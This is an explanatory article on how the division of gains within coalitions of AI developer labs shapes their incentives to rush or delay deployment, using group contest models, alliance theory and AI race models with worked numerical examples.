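# How the division of gains in AI developer coalitions affects aggressive and defensive deployment

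## What the members of an AI coalition share and choose

A developer coalition is a group of artificial intelligence (AI) companies that have agreed to share gains, inputs or commitments, while each company keeps some power to decide when and how it deploys its own systems. The companies, often called labs, train large AI models and sell access to them. Coalition members still compete with outsiders, and often with one another. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use the business term "coopetition" for this mixture, in which companies can agree not to undercut each other on safety and still compete on research. An agreement to share gains has to set each member's share, and these shares change what each member stands to gain by rushing a system to market or holding it back.

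### What members share and what they keep

Under a revenue share, one company pays another a percentage of its sales. Under an equity stake, a company owns part of its partner and profits when the partner's value rises, whichever company made the sales. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity a lab runs on. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing labs, compute is divided among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. A lab that moves compute into one use takes it from another. Model access allows one company to run, test or build on another's model. Safety information includes test results, reports of misuse and methods for finding faults. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety research as a way out of a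 "race to the bottom", in which labs cut safeguards to keep up with one another.

Coalition members receive revenue and equity after a success, but shared compute and model access change what they can do beforehand. A partner with a small share of the proceeds may therefore still deploy faster because of the coalition.

Companies can also share a commitment and nothing else. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each signatory promised internal safety controls, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these measures pools revenue, and Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and lets each lab choose its own speed. A signatory therefore keeps whatever it wins in the market by moving early.

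A member can keep control of several deployment decisions even in a much closer coalition. It may choose the release date, which tests must finish first, which customers get access, the price, and how quickly to expand the service. It may also decide how much compute to take from safety research when a deadline approaches. An agreement can restrict any of these decisions, but where it does not, the member's share of the gains is one of the main remaining influences on the choice.

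### Aggressive and defensive deployment

Suppose a lab has built a system that writes and runs software on its own, and its tests for misuse will last until June. A rival has announced a similar product for April. The lab could launch in March, with half the tests undone, to sign up customers first. This would be aggressive deployment, which means releasing or scaling a system earlier, or with fewer checks, to gain on rivals. Or it could show the system to a few large customers so that they don't leave, finish the tests, and open the service in June. This would be defensive deployment, which means moving only as fast as needed to avoid losses and keeping the checks in place.

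*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, uses the term "competitive dynamics" for the aggressive pattern, in which developers hurry to build and deploy for strategic or economic advantage and so raise the risk that they release unsafe and error-prone systems. Caution involves testing, which costs money, and may mean losing the advantage of being first. The size of that advantage is uncertain. Askell and colleagues point out that later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its market. They present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. If the advantage is small, labs have less reason to rush, however the gains are divided.

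"Defensive", as used above, means cautious release. This is close to what Askell and colleagues call responsible development, which includes a willingness to delay a system until the company has established that the system poses no risk to customers or the public. "Defensive" has two other meanings in the literature, and evidence about one meaning does not carry over to the others.

Research on conflict uses "defensive" for the side that protects what it has. De Dreu and Gross (2018), in *Revisiting the form and function of conflict*, contrast attackers, who seek gains through victory, with defenders, who guard the status quo against loss. A defender does best by matching the attacker's competitiveness, investing just enough not to lose. This can be a great deal, and De Dreu and Gross argue that people invest more in defence than in attack. A market leader that cuts its testing short because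 a challenger has done so is defending itself in this sense, but it is no longer deploying defensively, because it has given up the checks. The term "defensive alliance" has a related meaning, a treaty under which states promise to intervene only if someone attacks a member.

A lab might also use its system to protect others, for example by finding and fixing flaws in their software before criminals find them. The lab can do this carefully or in haste, and a flaw-finding tool that it releases in haste may help the criminals too.

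### A coalition of two labs out of three

Three labs, A, B and C, compete for a market worth 90 units of money. Each spends on speed through more engineers, more compute and shorter tests. This is a contest, meaning that rivals cannot recover what they spend and that spending more raises their chance of winning the prize. In this version, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, each lab's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Economists have built much of the theory of alliances on it.

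If the labs act alone, each spends 20 in equilibrium, meaning that no lab can do better by changing only its own spending. Each lab has a one in three chance of winning 90, which is worth 30 on average, so its average gain after spending is 10.

Now A and B form a coalition and agree that if either of them wins, both will share the 90. The sharing rule fixes how much each receives. Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, a survey of the theory, describes a family of rules proposed by the economist Shmuel Nitzan:

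member's share = (1 − α) × (own spending ÷ coalition's spending) + α × (1 ÷ number of members)

When α is 0, members divide the prize in proportion to what each contributed. When α is 1, they divide it equally, and values in between mix the two. A coalition could also fix an unequal split in advance, such as 60 to 40. The lab with 60 would then be a privileged member, meaning one with more than an equal share. The division can affect members' behaviour only if the coalition announces it before they act. In *Dividing the Spoils* (2026), a model of contests between teams, each team's manager publicly commits to a division before the members choose their effort, and members receive the reward only if their team wins.

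In the example, proportional division leaves spending unchanged from what it would be without a coalition, so A and B still spend 20 each. Under an equal split, A pays the whole cost of an extra unit of spending but receives only half of the coalition's expected extra winnings. If A and B together spend x and C spends z, A stops adding money when 45z ÷ (x + z)² falls to 1, and C stops when 90x ÷ (x + z)² falls to 1. Both conditions hold at x = 10 and z = 20.

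| How A and B divide the prize | A and B spend, each | C spends | Coalition's chance of winning | A and B clear, each | C clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to spending | 20 | 20 | 2 in 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Equally | 5 | 20 | 1 in 3 | 10 | 40 |

The equal split halves the total spent on speed, from 60 to 30, and the outsider gets the benefit. The two conditions fix only the sum that A and B spend, so the 5 and 5 in the table is the even case. If A spent all 10 and B spent nothing, B would net 15 and A would net 5. B would be free-riding, which means leaving effort or restraint to other members while taking a share of the result. De Dreu and Triki (2022), in *Intergroup conflict*, describe the same problem in groups of humans and other animals, where members hold back if they receive the spoils regardless of what they contributed, and the group becomes less likely to win. Human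 groups can respond by changing the division so that some members expect more, and researchers have tested the effect of such rules in an experiment on spoils in Ethiopia.

A coalition slows down when its members free-ride on each other's effort, but it speeds up when they free-ride on each other's restraint. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake, but with three labs, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. A coalition member can leave caution to its partner, just as B left the spending to A.

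In the table, A and B each net 10 under either rule, the same as they would alone, so they gain nothing by forming a coalition. Bloch reports that this result recurs in models with three rivals, where two have no reason to ally against the third unless the alliance makes them stronger together. For AI companies, shared compute or access to a partner's model could provide that extra strength. Any assessment of an agreement therefore needs to consider its shared inputs and its sharing rule together.

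The example is simpler than Gan's scenario in two ways. It gives everything to the winner, while Gan splits the total equally between a contested prize and value that every surviving lab keeps. Gan also makes the odds of winning depend on when each lab arrives. A lab that arrives one year before two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent when all three arrive together. These figures are illustrative and do not come from measurements of real labs. Labs gain less from speed when the contested prize is smaller or when arriving early does less to improve their chance of winning it.

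The example also assumes that A and B care only about the pot, a common benefit that members receive through the coalition's shared gains. The lab that launches first may also gain user data, a better reputation or new customers outside the agreement. These private benefits go to that lab alone. De Dreu and Triki list status and reputation, along with material spoils, among the reasons individuals join a group's fight. An equal split of the pot may do little to slow a lab that stands to gain large private benefits from launching early.

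### The outer race and the inner race

A and B are in two races at once. In the outer race, their coalition competes against C. In the inner race, they compete with each other over the division of the pot, business outside the agreement, and who will be ahead when the agreement ends. A sharing rule can affect both races, though not necessarily in the same direction.

In the three-lab example they do move together, because the same spending counts in both. Under proportional division, each unit that A spends raises the coalition's chance against C and also raises A's share at B's expense. An equal split removes the second motive but doesn't change the first, because A and B spent the same amount and so each already received half of whatever the coalition won. A therefore spends less, and the coalition spends less against C.

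The result changes if the inner race uses up resources of its own, for example if A and B assign engineers to copying each other's products or executives to arguing about the split. *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts* (Münster, 2005) models players who divide their resources between production, conflict inside their group and conflict with other groups. When the inner contest becomes less decisive, so that extra spending there does less to determine who gets what, players put more into the outer one. On this account, if A and B settle on a fixed split, they stop fighting each other and move the freed engineers to competing with C, so peace inside the coalition makes its deployment towards outsiders more aggressive. A more decisive contest between groups also draws resources out of the conflicts within them. *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside* (Münster and Staal, 2011) connects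 this pattern to the diversionary use of force, the idea that groups seek conflict abroad because of trouble at home.

An equal split of gains can slow a coalition or speed it up, and much depends on whether the same activity helps a member compete with both its partners and outsiders. Launching early probably does, since it takes customers from both. Disputing contract terms helps a member compete only with its partners.

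Promises to hold back add a further complication. Askell and colleagues treat restraint as a choice between cooperating and defecting. Let H stand for holding back and R for rushing, with the member's own choice written first and its partner's second, and let p be the probability that the partner holds back. The member then does better to hold back if

p × HH + (1 − p) × HR > p × RH + (1 − p) × RR

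where each pair of letters stands for the member's payoff in that case. Pooling the gains lowers RH, because a lab that rushes alone must hand over part of its winnings, and raises HR, because a lab that waits alone receives some of them. Both changes favour restraint. Askell and colleagues add that joint restraint may create more value in total and still leave one company worse off, and that cooperation becomes likelier if the companies can redistribute the gains. A coalition could use its sharing rule for this purpose, by giving more to the member that loses most from waiting.

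C does not share its gains with A and B, however. If A and B both wait and C does not, C may take the market, and HH shrinks for both of them. Pooling protects a cautious lab against its partner but not against labs outside the coalition. Even that protection may not last. *Brothers in Arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath) reports an experiment in which allies free-rode on each other much less than theory predicts while they faced an outside enemy, but their solidarity could fade quickly once the enemy was gone. A and B may find an equal split easier to honour while C is a serious threat.

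### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on sharing rules varies in how closely it matches the situation of AI companies. Models of group contests isolate the link between a member's share and its effort. Their results hold when their assumptions do, but the groups could equally be armies, lobbyists or labs. Models of AI races add a shared hazard and a prize for arriving early, with payoffs that the modellers choose. In group experiments, researchers observe behaviour instead of assuming it, though the participants risk far less than a company does. In simulated AI races, people or language models play the developers, so the setting is closer to that of AI companies, but the stakes are still artificial.

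Military alliances and profit pools in other industries involve real organisations with a great deal to lose, but they are hard to compare with AI coalitions because a state or a shipping line does not face the same technology or hazards. Contracts between AI companies give the actual terms on which labs divide revenue, equity and compute, and safety pacts and restricted releases record what labs promised and did. These sources bear most directly on the question, but a lab's release date also depends on its rivals, finances and regulators, so a faster launch after a new contract is weak evidence that the sharing rule caused the speedup. Proposals for sharing gains among developers set out what a rule is meant to achieve, and their predictions rest on the other evidence.

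## Group contest models: how a member's share sets its effort

In the three-lab example, a coalition faced a single outsider. Most of the economic literature instead studies contests between groups, where the same reasoning gives a general link between a member's share of the prize and how much it spends to win.

### The basic model

Two coalitions, A and B, compete for a prize V. Member i of coalition A spends x_i, and X_A is the sum of what A's members spend. A wins with probability X_A ÷ (X_A + X_B). If it wins, member i receives a share s_i of the prize, which the members agreed on beforehand. On average the member gains

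s_i × V × X_A ÷ (X_A + X_B) − x_i

An extra unit of spending costs the member 1. It raises the coalition's chance of winning by X_B ÷ (X_A + X_B)², and the member collects only its own share of that improvement. It therefore keeps adding money as long as

s_i × V × X_B ÷ (X_A + X_B)² > 1

The left side differs among A's members only in s_i. The member with the largest share therefore gains the most from another unit of spending. When that member stops spending, another unit is worth less than 1 to every member with a smaller share, so they spend nothing in equilibrium. *Optimal prize allocations in group contests* (Trevisan, 2020) credits this result to the economist Baik, in whose version the members differ in skill and only the most skilled one contributes. If several members tie for the largest share, the condition determines only their total spending, as in the three-lab example.

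A coalition's spending thus depends on its largest share and on its rival's. Call these a for coalition A and b for coalition B. Solving the two conditions together gives

X_A = V × a²b ÷ (a + b)²

X_B = V × ab² ÷ (a + b)²

A's chance of winning = a ÷ (a + b)

Economists call the spending "effort", and it can be anything that helps the group win. If customers go to whoever releases first, effort means speed, and a larger share pushes its holder towards aggressive deployment. If customers prefer the most reliable product, the same formulas predict that a larger share leads to more testing. The formulas don't show which of these markets AI companies are in. In the examples below, effort means speed unless otherwise noted.

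### Two coalitions of three labs

Suppose the prize is 90 and each coalition has three labs. A coalition can split the prize equally, giving each lab one third, or it can promise two thirds to one lab and one sixth to each of the others.

| Largest share in A, in B | A spends | B spends | A's chance of winning | A nets | B nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third, one third | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1 in 2 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
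| Two thirds, one third | 13.3 | 6.7 | 2 in 3 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| Two thirds, two thirds | 15 | 15 | 1 in 2 | 30 | 30 |

Each coalition nets more with a privileged member than without one, whatever the other does. When both have one, they spend twice as much as under equal splits, neither wins more often, and each nets 7.5 less. With these costs, a coalition always gains by raising its largest share further, beyond two thirds, until one lab takes the whole prize. Each side then spends 22.5 and nets 22.5, the same as if two single labs had faced each other.

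In the middle row, B spends slightly less than when both sides split equally, 6.7 units instead of 7.5. This is the "discouragement effect", in which a side has less to gain from fighting a stronger opponent. *The Logic of Human Intergroup Conflict* (Rusch 2023), a review of the theory, lists it among the predictions that hold across most models. On these numbers, a coalition that gave one member a large stake to frighten its rivals into slowing down would add 5.8 units to its own spending and cut theirs by only 0.8.

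Having a privileged member benefits coalition A as a whole but leaves its other two members worse off. If only A has a privileged member, that lab nets 26.7 and each partner nets 10. If both coalitions split gains equally and the cost is spread evenly, each of A's three members nets 12.5. The partners therefore have good reason to vote the arrangement down. The privileged lab could buy their consent by paying each of them 4 in advance. It would then net 18.7 and they would net 14, so all three would do better than under equal splits. The lab must pay whether or not the coalition wins, because a payment out of the winnings would reduce its share and therefore its spending.

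Trevisan avoids this bargaining by giving each group a manager who sets the division and wants only to win. A developer coalition usually has no such manager. Its members negotiate the shares themselves, and the lab that expects to be privileged is likely to argue for that division.

### When extra effort gets more expensive

The all-or-nothing result rests on a constant price of effort. Suppose instead that spending effort x costs x^k, with k greater than 1, so that each further unit costs more than the one before. Each member then stops where the rising cost of its next unit meets its share of the benefit, which makes its effort proportional to

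s_i^(1 ÷ (k − 1))

Every member with a positive share now contributes something, because the first bit of effort is almost no burden. How much the small shareholders contribute depends on k. The formula gives the following results for shares of two thirds, one sixth and one sixth, before the rival reacts.

| Cost of effort x | Privileged member's effort compared with each partner's | Coalition's effort compared with an equal split |
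|---|---|---|
| x^1.5 | 16 times | 50 percent higher |
| x² | 4 times | The same |
| x³ | 2 times | 6 percent lower |

Trevisan proves the general result that, when members are equally able, a group does best by giving the whole prize to one member if k is below 2 and by dividing it equally if k is above 2. If k is exactly 2, the division affects how much effort each member makes but not the group's total effort.

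When members differ in ability and k is above 2, the best division gives abler members larger shares, but the difference shrinks as costs get steeper. If one of two labs is twice as able as the other, Trevisan's formula gives it 80 percent at k = 2.5, 67 percent at k = 3 and 59 percent at k = 4. Trevisan also finds that, for k between 2 and 3, a group of mixed ability loses more often than a uniform group with the same average ability if both split equally, but wins more often if each group uses the division that suits it best. A strong lab with weak partners may therefore look harmless under an equal split but become the more aggressive competitor after it renegotiates the shares.

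The value of k for an AI company is hard to determine and probably differs by input. A lab that rents twice the compute pays roughly twice as much, as long as its suppliers have spare capacity. That is close to constant cost, where concentrated shares raise spending most. But if a lab squeezes a six-month test programme into one month, the first week saved may take little extra effort, while the last may require a great deal of overtime and lead to missed faults and lost staff. For that kind of effort, an equal split could produce at least as much haste as a privileged member would.

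### Paying members by what they contribute

Fixed shares change which members free-ride but don't eliminate free-riding. A coalition can address it directly by tying each member's share to its contribution. *Collective Rent Dissipation* (Nitzan, 1991) studied interest groups that compete for a fixed prize, and is the source of the mixed rule given earlier, which divides part of the prize equally and part by contribution.

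The two parts create very different incentives. Under the equal part, a member of a three-lab coalition still receives a third of the improvement in the coalition's chances. Under the contribution part, it receives x_i ÷ X_A of the coalition's winnings, and the coalition wins with probability X_A ÷ X, where X is the two coalitions' total spending. Multiplying these cancels X_A and leaves the member an expected share of x_i ÷ X. This equals its chance of winning if it competed alone against everyone, including its partners, so it has no reason to free-ride.

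If both coalitions use the same α, all six labs together spend

90 × (5 − 4α) ÷ 6

Total effort is 15 when the prize is split equally (α = 1), 45 when half of it is shared according to contribution, and 75 when all of it is. Each coalition's net gain falls from 37.5 to 22.5 to 7.5 across these three cases.

A coalition acting only in its own interest would still move in this direction. If B splits the prize equally and A divides just a quarter of it by contribution, A wins three times in four and nets 50.6. That is as much as A would net by promising the entire prize to one lab, and A's members still share most of the winnings equally. *Endogenous sharing rules in collective-group rent-seeking* (1995) models a two-stage contest in which groups first choose their sharing rules and members then choose their effort. Two groups of equal size both end up dividing the prize entirely by relative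 effort, and total spending rises to the level of Tullock's original contest between individuals. In the example, that level is 75, the amount six labs would spend without coalitions.

This rule needs somebody to measure contributions. Trevisan objects that models of it assume members can observe and reward relative effort at no cost, which limits the rule to few real cases. AI companies could easily count contributions such as chips supplied or revenue booked, but would struggle to count others, such as holding back a model they have doubts about. In practice, members would be paid for whatever the contract measures. Paying by sales encourages early release. Paying by completed safety tests might encourage later release, but it would also give members a reason to choose quick tests.

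Rivals may not see a coalition's sharing rule. *Prize-sharing rules in collective rent-seeking* (Flamand and Troumpounis, 2015) surveys models with public rules and models with private ones. A private rule affects only the coalition's own members, whereas a public rule can also discourage rivals. Companies often keep contract terms confidential, so the private-rule models probably fit many AI agreements better.

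### Do larger coalitions spend more?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups are worse than small ones at acting in their common interest. Each member of a large group receives a small share of any benefit, so each has less reason to contribute. Olson thought that successful groups overcome this with "selective incentives", rewards that go only to those who contribute. *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* (2010) treats rewarding members according to their contribution as one of these incentives.

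The basic model supports Olson when effort has a constant marginal cost. For example, suppose a coalition of two labs competes with a coalition of four for a prize of 90, and each coalition would split the prize equally among its members. The largest share is one half in the pair and one quarter in the larger coalition. The pair spends 10 in total, the four labs spend 5 in total, and the pair wins with probability two thirds.

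Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray replied in 2001 that this depends on how fast costs rise. With costs of x^k, a member of an equal coalition of n labs has a stake of V ÷ n, and its effort shrinks accordingly. But n members are now contributing, and each works at the cheap end of its cost curve. Before the rival responds, the coalition's total effort varies with its size as

n^((k − 2) ÷ (k − 1))

The exponent is negative when k is below 2 and positive when k is above 2. Doubling the membership halves total effort at k = 1.5 and raises it by about 40 percent at k = 3. In Esteban and Ray's terms, the larger group does at least as well as the smaller one if the cost of an extra unit of effort rises at least in proportion to effort.

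Effort also depends on the kind of prize. Labs have to divide revenue, but every member benefits in full from a favourable regulation or a technical standard that suits their products, so adding members does not dilute anyone's stake. *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* analyses prizes that are partly of this second kind, where groups choose their own sharing rules without their rivals seeing them. The larger group then always has the better chance of winning, unless the prize is purely private. Olson's argument therefore holds mainly for groups that compete for money and set their internal incentives badly.

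Evidence from animals mostly points the same way. Gareta García, van de Waal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies of conflicts between animal groups in *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*. In 25 of them, the larger group won more often than chance would predict. Vervet monkeys were the clearest exception. Their larger groups spread out further, and scattered groups lost more encounters. The count reduces each study to a yes or no, and monkeys, unlike companies, can't sign contracts. Still, the formulas above leave out the difficulty of coordinating, and a coalition of five companies, each with its own legal department, would presumably have some.

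Adding a partner can therefore either slow or speed up a coalition's deployment. If the coalition shares revenue equally and each increase in speed takes about the same resources as the last, a new member slows deployment by diluting everyone's stake. If the resources needed rise steeply with each increase, the coalition speeds up because the new member can add effort using fewer resources than existing members would need.

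### Privileged members who carry the others

Inequality can solve the free-rider problem by giving at least one member enough at stake to act. Gavrilets and Fortunato developed this idea in an evolutionary model of conflict between groups whose members differ in rank, and Sankey, Hunt and colleagues summarise the result in *Leaders of war*. High-ranking members get first access to whatever the group wins. Low-ranking members evolve to contribute little, but high-ranking members contribute so much that they more than make up the difference. Low-ranking members can even end up better off than high-ranking ones, because they benefit from a victory won through others' effort.

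In the constant-cost example, if both coalitions give one lab 40 percent and its two partners 30 percent each, the privileged lab pays the coalition's entire spending of 9 and nets 9. Each partner pays nothing and nets 13.5. The privileged lab would net more, 12.5, under an equal split with shared costs. It needs a share above one half to net more than each partner. A lab that negotiates for a slightly larger share than its partners may therefore end up paying all of the coalition's spending. Nitzan and Ueda (2014), in *Intra-group heterogeneity in collective contests*, likewise find conditions under which a large stake is a disadvantage to the member that holds it.

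Whether privilege makes a coalition more aggressive also depends on who decides to start a fight. Sankey and colleagues contrast Gavrilets and Fortunato's "heroic" leaders, who put in more effort than their share of the gains justifies, with the "exploitative" leaders in a model by Johnstone and co-authors. The latter decide whether the group goes to war, take an outsized part of the gains or a small part of the risk, and lead their followers into more escalated fights than the followers would choose. Sankey and colleagues simulated the evolution of both types over 20,000 rounds in 200 groups, each starting with one leader and 19 followers. Exploitative leaders did well when groups were small, few individuals moved between them and the groups met often. Heroic leaders did well under the opposite conditions, and their groups shifted more easily towards peaceful outcomes.

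Natural selection is a poor model of how a board of directors makes decisions, and the conditions in that simulation have no exact counterpart among companies. The distinction therefore applies to companies better than the results do. Suppose a lab receives 60 percent of a coalition's revenue and decides the launch date. If it also pays for the launch and for whatever goes wrong, it has a reason to hesitate. If a partner supplies the compute and covers the liability when customers sue, the same 60 percent gives the lab a reason to launch early. Predicting the effect of a sharing rule requires knowing how it divides losses as well as gains.

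### Fighting over the spoils

This assumes that the winners keep to the agreed division. If nobody can enforce it, the allies may fight each other after they win, and expecting that second fight weakens them in the first. Rusch calls such alliances "brittle" and attributes the weakness to a commitment problem, in which each ally would like to promise a peaceful division but none can bind itself to one.

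In the earlier example of two coalitions of three labs, suppose coalition A has no enforceable contract. If it wins the 90, its labs compete for the money in another contest of the same kind. They spend a total of 60 on that second contest, so winning the 90 is worth an expected 10 to each lab, compared with 30 under a binding equal split. If coalition B has such a split, A spends 1.9 against B's 5.6 in the contest between the coalitions and wins only one time in four.

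The difficulty gets worse for a small alliance against a strong outsider. In the three-lab example, A and B each netted 10 by acting alone against C. If they instead form an alliance and fight over the prize afterwards, each can expect to keep 22.5 from a victory. Together they spend 3.6 against C's 14.4, win one time in five, and net 2.7 each. In simple models, free-riding during the conflict and infighting after it leave alliance members worse off than they would be alone, yet alliances are common. Economists, including Kai Konrad and several co-authors, call this the alliance puzzle.

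Shared inputs such as compute can counteract the discouraging effect of later infighting on members' effort. Rusch notes that experiments confirm this effect but also show that loyalty between allies works against it.

An AI coalition with vague terms about who owns the joint product, or who keeps the customers when the agreement ends, should, somewhat perversely, be less aggressive towards outsiders, because its members save their effort for competing with each other. A coalition with a clear contract and a court to enforce it should compete harder because victory is worth more to its members, as in Münster's model. But the infighting under vague terms is wasteful. If both sides of the six-lab contest lack binding contracts, they put a total of 5 into fighting each other, and the winners then put 60 into dividing the prize.

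### One careless member

The models so far add together the efforts of a coalition's labs, so one hard-working member can make up for two idle ones. *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* (Sheremeta, 2011) compares this additive case with best-shot contests, where a group does as well as its best performer, and weakest-link contests, where it does as well as its worst.

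Research on capabilities can resemble a best-shot contest, in which only the highest effort in a group counts. If coalition members all sell the strongest model that any of them has built, the second-strongest adds little, so only one lab has a reason to make the effort and the others wait for it. Under an equal split, that lab could be any of the three labs, and each may delay in the hope that another will go first. Giving one lab a large share settles which lab will make the effort and increases how much effort it makes.

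Security is often closer to a weakest link. If all three members of a coalition hold copies of the same model, a thief will steal it from the least secure lab, whatever precautions the other two take. Suppose a large customer will award a contract worth 90 to one of two coalitions, and each coalition's chance of winning depends on the security of its least secure member. No lab will spend more on security than its least careful partner, because the extra spending would not improve the coalition's chance. Each will match its partners only up to the point where its own share still justifies the cost. The member with the smallest share reaches that point first, so it sets the level for everyone.

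This reverses the earlier result. When effort was additive, coalition A raised its chance of winning from one half to two thirds by giving a privileged member two thirds of the prize. In the security contest, the same change cuts the smallest share from one third to one sixth. If coalition B keeps its equal split and each coalition reaches the highest level of security that all its members will accept, A's chance falls to one third. The privileged lab would be willing to pay for better protection, but spending on its own security cannot make up for a partner's weaker security. It would have to pay for the partner's security, which the model does not allow but a real agreement could.

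Any common level of care below that "highest level" is also stable, because no lab gains by being more careful than the others. A coalition could therefore settle on too little care even with well-chosen shares. The groups in Sheremeta's experiments avoided this, with almost no free-riding in the weakest-link contests, but their members faced no outside pressure to launch by a set date.

A developer coalition usually has one sharing rule but needs both aggressive and defensive effort from its members. Giving one lab a large share strengthens the coalition's push for speed and new capabilities, but leaves the other members little reason to be careful. If the members share models or data, this carelessness also endangers the lab with the large share. A coalition that wants every member to be cautious has to give each one a share large enough to be worth protecting.

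### What the models assume away

In a group contest model, a member can lose only the money it spends. Models of AI races add the possibility that haste destroys the prize for everyone. Group contest models have no such shared hazard, so a higher chance of winning is pure gain in them, even if a lab gets it by skipping tests. The spending figures above are therefore best read as a measure of the pressure to compete, and they can't be converted into an amount of risk.

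The models also have little room for learning. Members choose their effort once, knowing everybody's costs and stakes. In a real race, a lab releases a system, sees how customers and rivals react, and changes its plans. It may be discouraged if it finds that its rival is far ahead, or speed up if it finds that the prize is larger than it thought. A lab that releases early also gains a private benefit, because it learns things about its own product that testing would not reveal.

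The most serious omission may be changes in membership. In the example with two coalitions of three and equal splits, each lab nets 12.5. If one of A's labs leaves to compete alone for the full 90, and its two former partners split their gains equally, the departing lab spends 20, wins two times in three and nets 40. Coalition B spends nothing, because its members have only 30 each at stake. On these assumptions, hardly any lab would stay in a coalition.

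Real labs do stay in coalitions, presumably because by leaving they would lose a partner's chips, customers or AI model, or the legal right to use what they built together. The contest model leaves out these ties, which affect how small a share a member will tolerate before it leaves. They can also reverse the effect of a sharing rule. A small share slows a lab that cannot leave, because it gains little from the coalition's success, but may lead a lab that can leave to prepare to compete alone, which makes it a faster rival.

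## AI race models: what sharing the prize changes

Models of AI races include a risk of disaster that all labs share. In these models, a larger share of the winnings gives a lab more to gain by finishing first, but also more to lose if anyone's system causes a disaster.

### Enmity and the size of second prize

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the team's "enmity", or how much worse off it is when another team succeeds instead.

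When none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1, where e is the enmity between teams. If μ is 1 and two teams have an enmity of 1, both choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity through trust, shared technology or joint projects. A sharing rule has the same effect in their formula. If the winner keeps two thirds of the prize and the loser gets one third, losing is worth half as much as winning, so enmity (e) is one half. At that level, two teams choose full safety, but five teams still face a 60 percent chance of disaster, down from 80 percent.

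*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the choice between safe and unsafe development as all or nothing. Safe developers work at normal speed and unsafe ones work m times as fast, but with probability p an unsafe developer has a setback and loses its winnings. Developers copy whichever behaviour earns more. When the race is short and the final prize far outweighs income along the way, developers would be better off if all were safe when p is above 1 − 1 ÷ m, but safe behaviour spreads only when p is above 1 − 1 ÷ (3m). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Developers face a dilemma between the two thresholds, where they would do best if all were safe but unsafe behaviour spreads.

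In that model, developers split the prize only when they tie. If the slower developer instead always receives a share S of what the faster one wins, the upper limit becomes 1 − 1 ÷ ((3 − 4S) × m), with the same payoffs. It falls from 78 to 67 percent when the slower developer gets a quarter, and to 33 percent when it gets half, which eliminates the dilemma. Below 33 percent, Han and colleagues find that haste is better for the developers as a group, so there is no problem for sharing to correct.

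### Gan's race between three labs

Gan estimates dates and probabilities for a similar race. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A lab that puts half its compute into capability research finishes the takeoff period in 18 months, while one that puts in a quarter takes 22.1 months.

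The arrival dates determine who is likely to win the contested prize. If lab n arrives after T_n months, its chance is

p_n = e^(−κ × T_n) ÷ (the sum of e^(−κ × T) over all labs)

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, and κ measures how strongly a lead improves a lab's odds. At the model's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Only differences in arrival dates matter, so if every lab arrived a month earlier, no lab's chances would change.

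A lab's payoff is

(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for waiting) × (Π × p_n + B)

where Π is the contested prize and B is the value that each lab keeps whether it wins or not. Gan makes Π three times B. With N = 3 labs, the contested share of the industry's total value, π = Π ÷ (Π + N × B), is one half.

Now consider whether a lab should slow down by a month when its rivals are level with it. Arriving a month sooner raises its payoff by r, or 0.25 percent, because it collects its money earlier. It also raises the payoff by κ × (N − 1) × π ÷ N, or 2.5 percent, because its odds of winning improve. Against these gains, the lab counts only one Nth of the danger its speed adds. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if a month is worth at least

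N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

The value of a month is how much one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard, the danger summed over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan calls the expression above the "racing hurdle." With three labs, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent a month.

Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff. The hurdle is then only r. No lab loses ground when all of them slow down together, and the joint payoff includes the whole danger.

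### Sharing the prize among all three labs

Suppose all three labs agree to divide half of the contested prize equally, whoever wins. Every surviving lab then keeps its share of that half, so π falls from 50 to 25 percent. If κ stays the same, the hurdle falls to 0.75 + 3.75, or 4.5 percent a month. In a race between level labs, the hurdle depends on κ and π only through their product, so halving π gives the same hurdle as Gan's case in which the contest is half as decisive. Dividing the whole prize equally gives the same hurdle as a contest in which speed doesn't matter.

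| Arrangement among three labs | Hurdle, percent a month | Compute for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes the contested prize | 8.25 | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Half of the prize divided equally | 4.5 | 8 percent | 29 months | 49 percent |
| All of the prize divided equally | 0.75 | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| Common rule on research | 0.25 | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

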